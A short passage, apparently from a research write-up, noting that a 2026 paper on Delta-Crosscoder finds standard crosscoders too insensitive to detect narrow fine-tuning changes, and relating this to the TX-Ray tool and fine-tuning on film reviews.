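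*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning produces, and proposes a version designed to detect them. Fine-tuning on film reviews is narrow, so a standard crosscoder might miss some of the changes that TX-Ray was built to find.
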